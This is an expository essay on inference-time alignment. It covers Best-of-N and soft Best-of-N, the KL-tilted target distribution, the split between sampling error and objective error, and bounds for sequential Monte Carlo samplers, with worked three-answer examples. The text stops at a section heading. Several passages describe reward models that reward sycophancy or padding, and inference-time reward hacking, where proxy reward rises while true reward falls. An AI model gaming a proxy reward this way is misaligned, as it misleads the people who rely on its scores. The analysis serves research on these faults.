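# Sampling error and objective error in inference-time alignment

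## What distribution does inference-time alignment try to sample from?

Inference-time alignment is a family of methods for improving a language model's answers without changing its weights. For each prompt, a procedure generates several candidate answers, or repeatedly revises one, and uses scores from a second model, the reward model, to choose which answer the user sees. Best-of-N, one of the simplest and most widely used procedures, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Developers use these methods when fine-tuning would cost too much or the weights are private, and they can change the reward without retraining the language model.

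Much of the theory treats inference-time alignment procedures as attempts to sample from a particular distribution, which is the model's own with probability shifted towards high-scoring answers. A bad answer can then arise because the procedure failed to sample from this distribution, or because it sampled accurately but wrong scores made the distribution favour bad answers. Telling these two errors apart requires defining the distribution exactly.

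### The base model

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, write it in this form, here for an answer y with tokens y_1 to y_T:

p0(y | x) = p0(y_1 | x) · p0(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p0(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

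For any one prompt, the language model is a probability distribution over complete answers. This distribution is the base model, p0. The prompt stays fixed from here on, so the notation p0(y) omits it. Drawing an answer from p0 takes little compute, since the model does this in ordinary use.

### The proxy reward and the true reward

The score r(y) usually comes from comparisons. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a function whose differences predict the choices. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

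P(raters prefer y to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Fitting r means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, the data determine r only up to an added constant. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) considers choices that no Bradley–Terry score fits, as when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training then converges to the closest fit, which depends on how often raters compared each pair. Two developers who use the same raters but different pairs could therefore end up with different rewards.

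The designer cares about something else, such as whether a proof is correct or whether advice helps the person who asked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the designer never sees the true reward r* and has only an imperfect model of it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, likewise distinguish a computable proxy reward from a true or "gold" reward that is often latent.

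Part of the gap comes from the raters' choices, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still differ from r*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects agreement rates from early projects that trained on human feedback. Annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another, and with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Such disagreement is partly noise, which more data would average out, but more data would not remove biases that raters share. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that the length of an answer confounds human judgements of quality, and that annotators systematically reward sycophancy, meaning agreement with what the user already believes.

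The fitted models add errors of their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them at or near the state of the art. When a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" was put in front of a correct answer, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Another test used school mathematics problems and lengthened the right answer from about 170 words to about 480 without changing its correctness. An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against this bias, penalised length so much that they ranked some concise wrong answers above correct ones. These constructed tests show that r can change while correctness stays the same, but not how often ordinary answers cause the same errors.

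### The objective and its solution

Maximising the expected proxy reward alone would produce a distribution that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be undesirable even if r were perfect, because the model would lose its diversity and any usable expression of uncertainty. The usual remedy is to penalise moving away from the base model, which requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

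The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under q than under p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if q ever produces an answer that p never does.

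Total variation distance, which is common in guarantees about samplers, is

TV(q, p) = ½ Σ_y |q(y) − p(y)|

The total variation distance, TV(q, p), is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p give to the same set of answers. It ranges from 0 to 1. If a reward lies between 0 and R, its averages under q and p differ by at most R · TV(q, p).

With KL as the penalty, the objective for a distribution q over answers is

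J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − beta · KL(q ‖ p0)

where E_q is the average over answers drawn from q and the temperature beta, a positive number, fixes the price of departing from the base model. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give it as the standard problem of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fine-tuning on preferences. Fine-tuning and inference-time alignment therefore share an ideal. Fine-tuning approximates it once, in the weights, for all prompts together, while an inference-time procedure approximates it afresh for each prompt.

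The solution takes three lines. First write J as a single sum:

J(q) = −beta · Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / [p0(y) exp(r(y)/beta)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum gives the tilted target:

p_beta(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z, with Z = Σ_y p0(y) exp(r(y)/beta)

Replacing the bracket by Z · p_beta(y) then gives

J(q) = beta · log Z − beta · KL(q ‖ p_beta)

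The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when q = p_beta, so p_beta is the unique maximiser. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the mathematics to work on information projection by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975.

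The last line of the derivation also shows that any other distribution q falls short of the best possible J by exactly beta · KL(q ‖ p_beta). *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) uses this identity to turn statements about distance into statements about the objective. But because J contains r rather than r*, a procedure can have no shortfall and still return bad answers.

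A large beta keeps p_beta close to the base model, and as beta shrinks towards zero, p_beta concentrates on the highest-scoring answer. Adding a constant to r doesn't change p_beta because Z absorbs it, so it doesn't matter here that preference data don't determine that constant. The scale of r does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

The standard tilt is exponential, but *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defines test-time alignment for any non-negative tilt function. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the base probabilities by the reward itself. For a mathematics problem, this reward can be 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise.

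### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Base probability p0 | Proxy reward r | p0 · exp(r) | Target at beta = 1 | Target at beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At beta = 1, the fourth column sums to Z = 2.154, and dividing each entry by Z gives the target distribution. The expected proxy reward rises from 0.5 under the base model to 1.06 under the target, which has a KL divergence of 0.30 and a total variation distance of 0.32 from the base model. Halving beta raises the expected proxy reward to 1.59, the KL divergence to 1.06, and the total variation distance to 0.56.

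At beta = 1, the penalty is large enough to make always returning C worse than leaving the base model unchanged. Always returning C would get the maximum reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10 = 2.30, giving J = −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the base model and 0.77 for the target. The table does not include r*. Even if C is a confident mistake, its rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.66 is the correct solution to the problem as the designer posed it.

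### The Bayesian reading

Under Bayes' rule, a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The tilted target p_beta has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and exp(r/beta) as the likelihood, with the reward supplying the evidence. Sampling from p_beta then amounts to sampling what the base model would write, given that the answer is good.

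In their appendix they make the step explicit with a yes-or-no "optimality variable", defining the probability that it equals 1, given an answer y, as exp(r(y)). This is a valid probability only if the reward is never positive, which subtracting a constant can ensure. The designer stipulates this likelihood. An ordinary statistical likelihood describes how data came about, so data can count against it, but nobody has observed an optimality variable. Fan therefore calls exp(r/beta) a pseudo-likelihood and the whole operation a generalised Bayes update.

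The stipulation is only partly arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers y to y' are exp(r(y) − r(y')), and at beta = 1 the tilt multiplies the base model's odds by exactly this factor. In the example, the base odds of C against A are 1 to 6 and raters would prefer C at about 7.4 to 1, so the target's odds are about 1.2 to 1. However, the odds that an answer wins a comparison differ from the odds that it is good, and the match holds only at beta = 1. At beta = 0.5 the tilt squares the preference odds, as if a second, independent rater had given the same verdict. Preference data alone do not justify that, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

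Inference-time alignment also lacks an advantage of Bayesian statistics, where more data normally move the posterior towards the truth, provided the model is sound. More computation at inference time brings the output closer to p_beta, but it adds no evidence about r*.

### Why exact sampling is hard

The obstacle is Z, a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

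Khalaf and colleagues show that generating the answer token by token, as the base model does, doesn't avoid the sum. The right probability for the next token depends on the rewards of the answers it could lead to, so each token needs its own sum over all continuations. Let V(s) be the average of exp(r/beta) over completions of a partial answer s sampled from the base model. Under the target distribution, the next token v has probability proportional to p0(v | s) · V(s followed by v). *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that if V were known exactly, the work of sampling would grow only in proportion to the length of the answer, whereas without such guidance the problem is typically intractable. A process reward model, which scores partial answers, is in effect an estimate of V, and Golowich and colleagues treat it as one.

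Comparing two complete answers is much easier. The ratio p_beta(y)/p_beta(y') does not involve Z at all, because it cancels.

### Procedures that approximate the target

Best-of-N needs only draws from the base model and scores:

1. Draw y_1, …, y_N independently from p0.
2. Compute r(y_1), …, r(y_N).
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with a lottery:

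3. Return y_i with probability exp(r(y_i)/beta) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/beta).

Soft best-of-N is an exact sampler in the sense that, for a fixed beta, its output distribution approaches p_beta as N grows. Best-of-N has no beta, and Faria and Smith point out that it does not converge to a target set in advance, because increasing N keeps moving it towards higher rewards and further from the base model. On the three answers above, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The probability of C matches the target at beta = 1, but the probability of A is less than half its target value. With N = 20, the probability of C rises to 0.88.

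Rejection sampling draws an answer y from p0 and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/beta), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. Otherwise it discards the answer and draws again. The answers it keeps follow p_beta exactly. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) choose the acceptance probabilities adaptively in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, which loses some accuracy but needs many fewer draws.

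Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends many partial answers in parallel and weights each by the ratio of its new process-reward score to its previous one. It then redraws the set in proportion to these weights, which tends to duplicate promising partial answers and drop weak ones. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this procedure for language models. Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance between its output distribution and the target by a quantity that shrinks as the number of partial answers grows.

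Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) keeps one current answer and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It moves to the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities. Z cancels in this ratio, and the chain's distribution approaches p_beta over many steps. QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, generates each proposal by cutting the current answer at a random position and having the base model rewrite the rest.

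In the example, at beta = 1, rejection sampling keeps 14% of the draws of A, 37% of those of B and all of those of C, or 29% of draws overall. At beta = 0.5, the tilt is stronger and the overall share falls to 15%, so each accepted answer takes nearly twice as many draws, even with only three possible answers.

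## What separates a sampling error from an objective error?

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from Georgetown University's CSET, separates the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. In inference-time alignment, each corresponds to a probability distribution over answers, so we can calculate how much true reward the designer loses between one and the next.

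### Three distributions and two gaps

Ideally, the designer would tilt the base model by the true reward. The result is the true tilt:

p_true(y) = p0(y) exp(r*(y)/beta) / Z_true

where Z_true makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since the designer cannot compute r*, the declared target is p_beta, which has the same base model and the same beta but uses the proxy reward r. The procedure then produces answers from a distribution q, which may or may not be close to p_beta.

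Let T(q) be the average true reward of answers drawn from q. The procedure's shortfall against the true tilt splits into two parts:

T(p_true) − T(q) = ( T(p_true) − T(p_beta) ) + ( T(p_beta) − T(q) )

The left bracket is the objective error, which remains even if the procedure samples p_beta exactly. The right bracket is the effect of sampling error on true reward. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to analyse soft best-of-N.

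Reducing the objective error takes better information about r*, while reducing the sampling error takes more computation. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly takes the reward model's error as given and leaves it in the final bound. They count both the information and the computation needed when rewards are either 0 or 1. If the base model gives a good answer with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) log(1/ε) candidates are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. For γ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, that is 16 candidates.

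Picking out the good candidate requires labelled examples. Hanneke and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of reward functions, and prove that a finite number of examples suffices exactly when the class has a finite "alignment dimension". This is the largest number of answer pairs such that, whichever answer in each pair is labelled good and the other bad, some function in the class fits all the labels. If the class can fit every such labelling for arbitrarily many pairs, extra candidates at inference time do not help.

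### How large the effect of sampling error can be

Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and R. The effect of sampling error is

Σ_y (p_beta(y) − q(y)) r*(y)

The total variation bound given earlier puts this sum between −R · TV(p_beta, q) and R · TV(p_beta, q). The bound holds because both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting R/2 from every reward leaves the sum unchanged and puts every reward within R/2 of zero. A small total variation distance therefore guarantees a small effect, but we can't tell from a large distance whether the effect is a loss or a gain.

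The example with three answers can show both errors. Suppose only B is a good answer, so the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model still gives them 0, 1 and 2, so it scores C, a bad answer, above B. Suppose also that the sampler doesn't use the scores and returns a single draw from the base model, so q = p0. The average true reward is then the probability of B under p0.

| | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 |
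|---|---|---|
| True reward under the true tilt | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| True reward under the tilted target | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| True reward under the base model | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Objective error | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Effect of sampling error | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Total shortfall | 0.24 | 0.46 |

At beta = 1, replacing this sampler with an exact one would raise the true reward from 0.30 to 0.38. At beta = 0.5, the same replacement would lower it to 0.27. The total variation distances, 0.32 and 0.56 respectively, allow much larger changes in either direction.

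The sign changes because tilting raises the probability of B only if B's weight, exp(r/beta), exceeds the average weight of the base model's answers. At beta = 1, B has a weight of 2.72 and the average is 2.15. At beta = 0.5, B's weight rises to 7.39, but C's rises to 54.6, which raises the average to 8.28. B's weight equals the average at beta = 1/log 6, or about 0.56. At any lower beta, the base model gives B a higher probability than the tilted target does.

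Research on machine translation found a much larger effect of this kind. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the system misses the translation its model scores highest, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The usual search method, beam search, keeps a fixed number of promising partial translations at each step and often misses the highest-scoring translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search that always finds it. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far.

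On 2,169 English sentences, beam search with ten partial translations failed to find the model's most probable German translation 57.7% of the time, but it still scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Exact search scored only 2.1, because the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne then changed the objective by dividing each score by the translation's length. On the half of the test set where they could run this comparison, exact search improved from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. The parallel with inference-time alignment is loose, because these systems looked for a single most probable output and had no reward model, but search errors had clearly hidden a fault in the objective.

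Better answers can also accompany a larger distance from the target when the target is faultless. Golowich and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on mathematics problems, with the base model's distribution over correct solutions as the target. An exact sample from this target is always correct, so sampling error can only lower accuracy. They varied how sharply a process reward model separated good partial solutions from bad ones, and on ten problems compared the divergence of its scores from the ideal partial scores with the accuracy of the answers. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores removed more of the wrong partial solutions but also lost some types of correct solution. That loss increases the divergence but does not reduce accuracy, since one correct solution is enough.

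The objective error can be negative too. If the proxy reward were exactly twice the true reward, the tilted target at beta = 1 would equal the true tilt at beta = 0.5, and its true reward would be 0.76 instead of 0.54. This is possible because p_true maximises true reward minus a KL penalty, and the target tilted by the exaggerated proxy gains true reward by moving further from the base model than the designer intended. Once the penalty is included, p_beta can never score higher than p_true, and the gap between them is beta · KL(p_beta ‖ p_true).

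### Classifying the hard cases

The test for each fault is whether it would remain if the procedure sampled its declared target perfectly.

A wrong score on a finished answer passes this test because the score is part of the target's definition, so it causes objective error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a flawed reward into a true component and a spurious one, and shows that the spurious component multiplies the tilt by an extra factor. In the example, the spurious component is 0 for A and B and 2 for C, so it multiplies C's probability under the true tilt by exp(2/beta) before normalising. This factor is 7.4 at beta = 1 and 54.6 at beta = 0.5. The paper adds that a spurious feature may correlate with quality in the preference data but not in deployment. A reward that looked predictive in training can then lower the share of acceptable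 answers.

A wrong score on a partial answer causes sampling error if the score of the finished answer defines the target. The same mistake causes objective error if the designer defines the target through the partial scores, for instance by adding up a score for every step. Golowich and colleagues assume in their theory that finished answers get the right score, and errors in the process reward then matter less as the number of partial answers grows. In their mathematics experiments, one learned model scores both partial and finished solutions, so its mistakes can cause both kinds of error.

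A badly chosen beta is an objective error, because exact sampling does not correct it, but it may not appear in the gap between the two tilts. With a perfect proxy and beta = 10, the two tilts are identical and an exact sampler has no sampling error, yet the average true reward in the example is only 0.32. To capture this loss, Aminian and colleagues add a third term, the gap between the best possible policy and the true tilt. The best policy in the example always returns B and earns 1, so the sampler that only draws from the base model earns 0.70 less at any beta. At beta = 1, 0.46 of this loss comes from the limited tilt, 0.16 from the wrong reward and 0.08 from poor sampling. At beta = 0.5, the figures are 0.24, 0.49 and −0.03.

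A beta can be too small as well as too large. In the example, the target's true reward peaks at 0.38 when beta is about 1.12. As beta drops below that, the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising while the true reward falls, which is how Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking. But if the designer declares one beta and the software runs with another, that is a sampling error.

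A defective base model affects both tilts, so much of the harm can cancel out of the gap between them. If the base model never produces a good answer, neither does p_true, and the objective error is zero even though every answer is bad. The harm appears in the third term, which is at most beta · log(1/p0(best)), where p0(best) is the base model's probability of giving one of the best answers. A bad base model, like a bad beta, is a fault in the declared target, and a designer can correct for it there. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* changes the target by adjusting the base model's sampling temperature as well as the reward tilt. But if a developer declares the full base model and then draws candidates with a setting that cuts off unlikely words, the missing answers are a sampling error. A weak base model can also make sampling harder, because good candidates are rare.

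Best-of-N may have no declared target, and without one only the total shortfall has a definite value. Measuring best-of-N against a tilted target requires choosing beta. In the example, best-of-4 returns B with probability 0.53. For these same answers, the effect of sampling error is −0.15 against the target at beta = 1, −0.26 at beta = 0.5, and −0.53 if the target is to always return the highest-scoring answer, which best-of-N approaches as N grows.

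### Two ways of dividing up the regret

Two papers from 2026 give bounds on regret, the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the procedure in use, but they divide it differently.

Aminian and colleagues bound the gap between the best policy and the output of soft best-of-N with one term for each of three steps, which go from the best policy to the true tilt, then to the tilted target, then to the output. The first term comes from the limited tilt and shrinks as beta grows. The second comes from the wrong reward and grows with the proxy's error and with the rarity of top answers under the base model. The third comes from sampling and shrinks as N grows. The paper also replaces every reward with its rank among the base model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proxy that doubles the true reward then counts as free of error, which suits best-of-N because it uses only the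 ranking.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compare both the best policy and the procedure with the base model. The best policy's advantage over the base model counts as a loss that no selection rule can change. They offset this loss with the gain in proxy reward from tilting, minus a penalty for reward error that grows as the target moves away from the base model. They measure sampling error by how much it could reduce proxy reward, and bound this reduction by 2R · TV.

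Both papers therefore treat sampling error only as harmful. Aminian and colleagues start from a term that can be negative, but replace it with an upper bound that cannot be. That bound is twice the total variation distance, although the distance itself would be enough for rewards between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues have no term for a gain in true reward from poor sampling. An upper bound can validly leave out such gains, but a designer who followed it could be misled. In the example at beta = 0.5, replacing the base-model sampler with an exact one lowers the bound in *Best-of-Tails* from 4.75 to 2.51, while the actual regret rises from 0.70 to 0.73. Similarly, in the paper's experiments, soft best-of-N came closer to its target as N grew from 1 to 1,024, but its true reward typically rose at first and then fell.

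The bounds are also loose. In a numerical example from Aminian and colleagues, the base model produces a top answer 5% of the time, N is 256 and the reward model is sometimes completely wrong. Their bound on regret for best-of-N is then about 9.3, although regret cannot exceed 1. Such results identify the quantities that regret may depend on, but they can't show how much of an observed loss comes from each error.

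For their lower bound, Aminian and colleagues reverse the order of the steps. They first compare the best policy with soft best-of-N run on the true reward, and then switch the sampler from the true reward to the proxy. The sampler in the example ignores all scores, so this switch changes nothing. With this order, the entire shortfall of 0.24 at beta = 1 counts as sampling error, and the objective error is zero. At beta = 0.5, sampling error accounts for all 0.46 and is no longer negative.

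Putting the reward first shows what a better sampler would achieve with the existing reward model, while putting the sampler first shows what a better reward model would achieve with the existing sampler. Developers deciding whether to use more computation on each prompt need to know what a better sampler would achieve, since they have only the proxy to sample with. The decomposition given at the start is preferable for this reason, though the alternative isn't wrong.

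### Is every procedure exact for some reward?

A more basic objection is that the distinction is arbitrary. Take any output distribution q that gives some probability to every answer the base model can produce, and to no others, and define a new reward:

r_q(y) = beta · log( q(y) / p0(y) )

Tilting the base model by r_q gives p0(y) · q(y)/p0(y), which is q(y), so every such procedure is an exact sampler for some reward. In the example, best-of-4 samples exactly from the target at beta = 1 if the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 2.09 and 2.77 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Even the sampler that ignores the scores is exact for a reward of zero everywhere. On this description, sampling error never occurs and every bad answer results from the objective.

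The algebra is correct, and researchers use it deliberately. Golowich and colleagues wanted a target they could sample perfectly for comparison. They set the reward to the ratio between an answer's probability under another prompt and its probability under the original one. Multiplying the base probabilities by this ratio gives the model's output distribution for the other prompt, which anyone can sample directly. But they fixed this reward before running the sampler, so they could measure how far its output was from the target.

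The objection instead derives the reward from the output. Any output distribution matches a target derived from it, so this description would fit every possible output. The derived reward also changes with the procedure. Best-of-4 and best-of-8 need different rewards to make their outputs exact, although the developer has changed only the number of draws. The declared reward stays the same, and it can be used with beta to predict what soft best-of-N will approach as N grows. Sampling error is therefore always relative to a declared target, and given that target, its size is a matter of fact.

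A redescription can still be informative if someone then tests it. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective that beam search solves exactly. They subtracted a penalty from the translation's log probability. In the simplest case, the penalty grows whenever the chosen word is less probable than the best one available at that step. As the weight on the penalty goes to infinity, the exact solution becomes the output of greedy search, which is beam search with a single partial translation. A similar penalty on sets of translations gives beam search in general. In this limit, the objective merely restates the algorithm, because it forbids every choice the algorithm would not make.

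However, the penalty suggested the hypothesis that beam search works well because it favours text that spreads information evenly across the sentence. Meister and colleagues turned this into objectives with a finite penalty and ran exact search on them. The translations were about as good as those from beam search. A better objective could therefore explain what had looked like lucky search errors, and the evidence for this came from exact search rather than beam search.

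Answers alone therefore cannot show which error produced them, because the same q can match one target perfectly and another poorly. An investigator also needs the declared base model, reward and beta, some of which may not exist for plain best-of-N. A developer might also have chosen N by checking answers against human judgement and stopping when quality began to fall. The remaining distance from p_beta is still a sampling error, but the developer left it on purpose, and removing it would make the answers worse. The declaration must also come before the results, since anyone who picks the target afterwards can attribute the same bad answers to either error.

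## What makes a sampler miss its target?

Once a designer has specified the base model, the reward and beta, any distance between the output distribution and p_beta comes from the sampling procedure. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a useful example because each of its three operations can add a different error, and Golowich and colleagues have bounded their combined effect.

### Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

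SMC grows N partial answers, or particles, in parallel. It scores each partial answer s with V̂(s), a process reward model's estimate of the ideal score V(s), which is the average of exp(r/beta) over the base model's completions of s. Starting from N empty answers, SMC repeats three operations:

1. Extend: the base model adds a token, or a block of tokens, to each particle.
2. Weight: a particle that has grown from s to s' gets the weight V̂(s')/V̂(s).
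3. Resample: SMC draws N particles from the current set, with probability proportional to weight.

After the last extension, SMC returns one particle, which it draws in proportion to the final weights.

If we multiply a particle's weights along its whole history, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the finished answer divided by a constant. An error in an intermediate score therefore doesn't change the target, but it can cause resampling to remove particles that would have scored well later. Suppose an unusual opening to a proof is correct, but its V̂ is a hundred times too low. Resampling will probably drop it. If a copy survived, its weight would rise a hundredfold once later scores were accurate, but usually no copy survives.

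Extending causes errors when the base model rarely writes the continuations that the target favours. Resampling adds errors because N is finite and copies share the same opening, so 64 particles may contain far fewer than 64 independent answers. Some versions, such as the one in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), resample only when the weights become too uneven. The usual measure of this unevenness is the effective sample size, which *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as 1/Σ w_i² for weights w_i that sum to 1. For 64 particles, it is 64 when the weights are equal and just under 4 when one particle holds half the weight and the other 63 share the rest equally.

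### A bound on the distance from the target

Let H be the number of extensions and q the distribution of SMC's output over repeated runs. Let p_h be the distribution we would get by sampling finished answers from p_beta and cutting each one off after h extensions. It is proportional to p0(s)V(s). Replacing V with the estimate V̂ gives a second distribution, p̂_h. Golowich and colleagues prove that

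TV(q, p_beta) ≤ √(C/N) · ( H + Σ_{h=1}^{H−1} √χ²(p_h ‖ p̂_h) )

N is the number of particles, and quadrupling it halves the bound.

C measures coverage one step at a time. It is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next step above the base model's. If we treat the three answers in the earlier example as single steps, answer C has the largest factor, 3.4 for beta = 1 and 6.6 for beta = 0.5. A stronger tilt therefore requires more particles. Longer blocks reduce H but tend to raise C, because the factors for the tokens in a block multiply.

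The chi-squared divergence, χ²(p ‖ p̂) = Σ p(s)²/p̂(s) − 1, measures how misleading the partial scores are. It is zero when p̂ equals p, and it grows much more when the scores nearly eliminate good openings than when they waste particles on bad ones. If bad scores give half of p̂ to dead ends and leave the rest in proportion, the divergence is 1. If they instead give a probability of 0.001 to an opening that should have 0.5, the divergence is about 249.

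The separate H inside the brackets remains even if every partial score is perfect. With C = 2, H = 100 and perfect scores, the bound requires at least two million particles to guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1. If the divergence is 1 at every step, it requires about eight million. Nobody runs SMC on this scale, so the bound is more useful for identifying the causes of error than for choosing N.

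A few extreme scores can make both the divergence and the bound infinite. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second version that uses a chosen threshold M. At each step, they take the share of p_h on partial answers whose probability p̂_h underestimates by a factor of at least M. The bound is the sum of these shares plus H√(MC/N). If the scores give almost no weight to 1% of the target at a single step, they add 0.01 to the bound, and using more particles does not reduce this part for a fixed M.

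Both versions assume the score of a finished answer is correct, meaning V̂(y) equals the weight exp(r(y)/beta) that defines the target. This assumption rules out objective error. The theorem limits the distance from p_beta but not from the true tilt, p_true.

### Why perfect partial scores are not enough

Golowich and colleagues construct a case with perfect partial scores to show that the dependence on H is real. The base model writes a string of digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and each 1 doubles the weight of the finished string. So under the target, each digit is independently 1 with probability 2/3.

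With two particles, the probability that neither draws a 1 for a given digit is 1/4, that exactly one does is 1/2, and that both do is 1/4. Since a 1 has twice the weight of a 0, resampling picks a 1 with probability 0, 2/3 or 1 in these three cases. The overall probability of picking a 1 is therefore 0.583, below the target's 0.667.

SMC falls short because it divides the weights by their total at every step. The total is 4 when both particles draw a 1 and 2 when neither does, so the first outcome should count twice as much, but the division makes them count equally. The total varies less with more particles, so the probability of a 1 rises to 0.627 with four particles and 0.662 with 32.

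A small shortfall on each digit adds up over a long string. In 1,000 digits the target has 667 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 15. SMC with four particles averages 627, and the total variation distance is about 0.8. With 32 particles the average is 662 and the distance is about 0.12. In this example the error grows in proportion to √H/N until it nears its maximum, so the number of particles has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the length. The upper bound requires growth with the square of the length, and nobody has yet proved matching bounds.

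The general proof uses the same mechanism. Suppose we multiply together the average weights from each step of a run. With suitable scaling, this product averages Z over many runs, where Z is the constant that normalises p_beta. If each run counted in proportion to its product, the output would follow p_beta exactly. Ordinary SMC counts all runs equally, and its error is at most half the product's average relative distance from Z.

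One repair is to accept a whole run with probability proportional to its product, and otherwise start again. If V̂ is always within a constant factor of V, this repair requires the number of particles to grow only with log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted error, whereas ordinary SMC's guarantee requires growth with 1/δ².

Golowich and colleagues also add rejection sampling inside each step. The algorithm picks a random particle s from the previous set, lets the base model extend it to s', and accepts s' with probability V̂(s')/(η V̂(s)), where η must be at least as large as any ratio V̂(s')/V̂(s). It repeats this until it has accepted N particles. A particle's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on the other particles' draws. In the example, the algorithm would accept every 1 and accept each 0 with probability 1/2, so an accepted digit is 1 with probability exactly 2/3, even when N is 1.

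The bound for this algorithm is (1/√N) · Σ √χ²(p_h ‖ p̂_h), which is zero when the partial scores are perfect. But the algorithm spends time on rejected draws, and its expected running time grows in proportion to N·H·η. A small η is enough for a digit string, but a language model may need a larger one because a single unexpected token can raise a score sharply. Golowich and colleagues describe the corresponding coverage factor in their own experiments as extremely large and essentially impossible to compute.

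Neither repair removes the need for more particles on longer answers when the scores are imperfect. Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound for every "myopic" particle method, meaning one that never uses later scores to decide which earlier partial answers to keep. They allow the scores to be wrong by a factor of up to e³, about 20, and set C to 2. When the number of steps H is large enough, no such method with at most log H/(4 log log H) particles can guarantee a total variation distance of at most 1/3. Some set of answers with at least half the target's probability can then receive less than H^(−1/5) of the output, which is about 6% for a million steps.

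However, the required number of particles grows very slowly, and the formula gives only 1.3 at a million steps. The theorem shows that no myopic method can work with a fixed number of particles at every length, but it does not show that ordinary answers need many particles. It does not cover methods that look ahead or backtrack, for example by deleting recent tokens.

### A test with a known target

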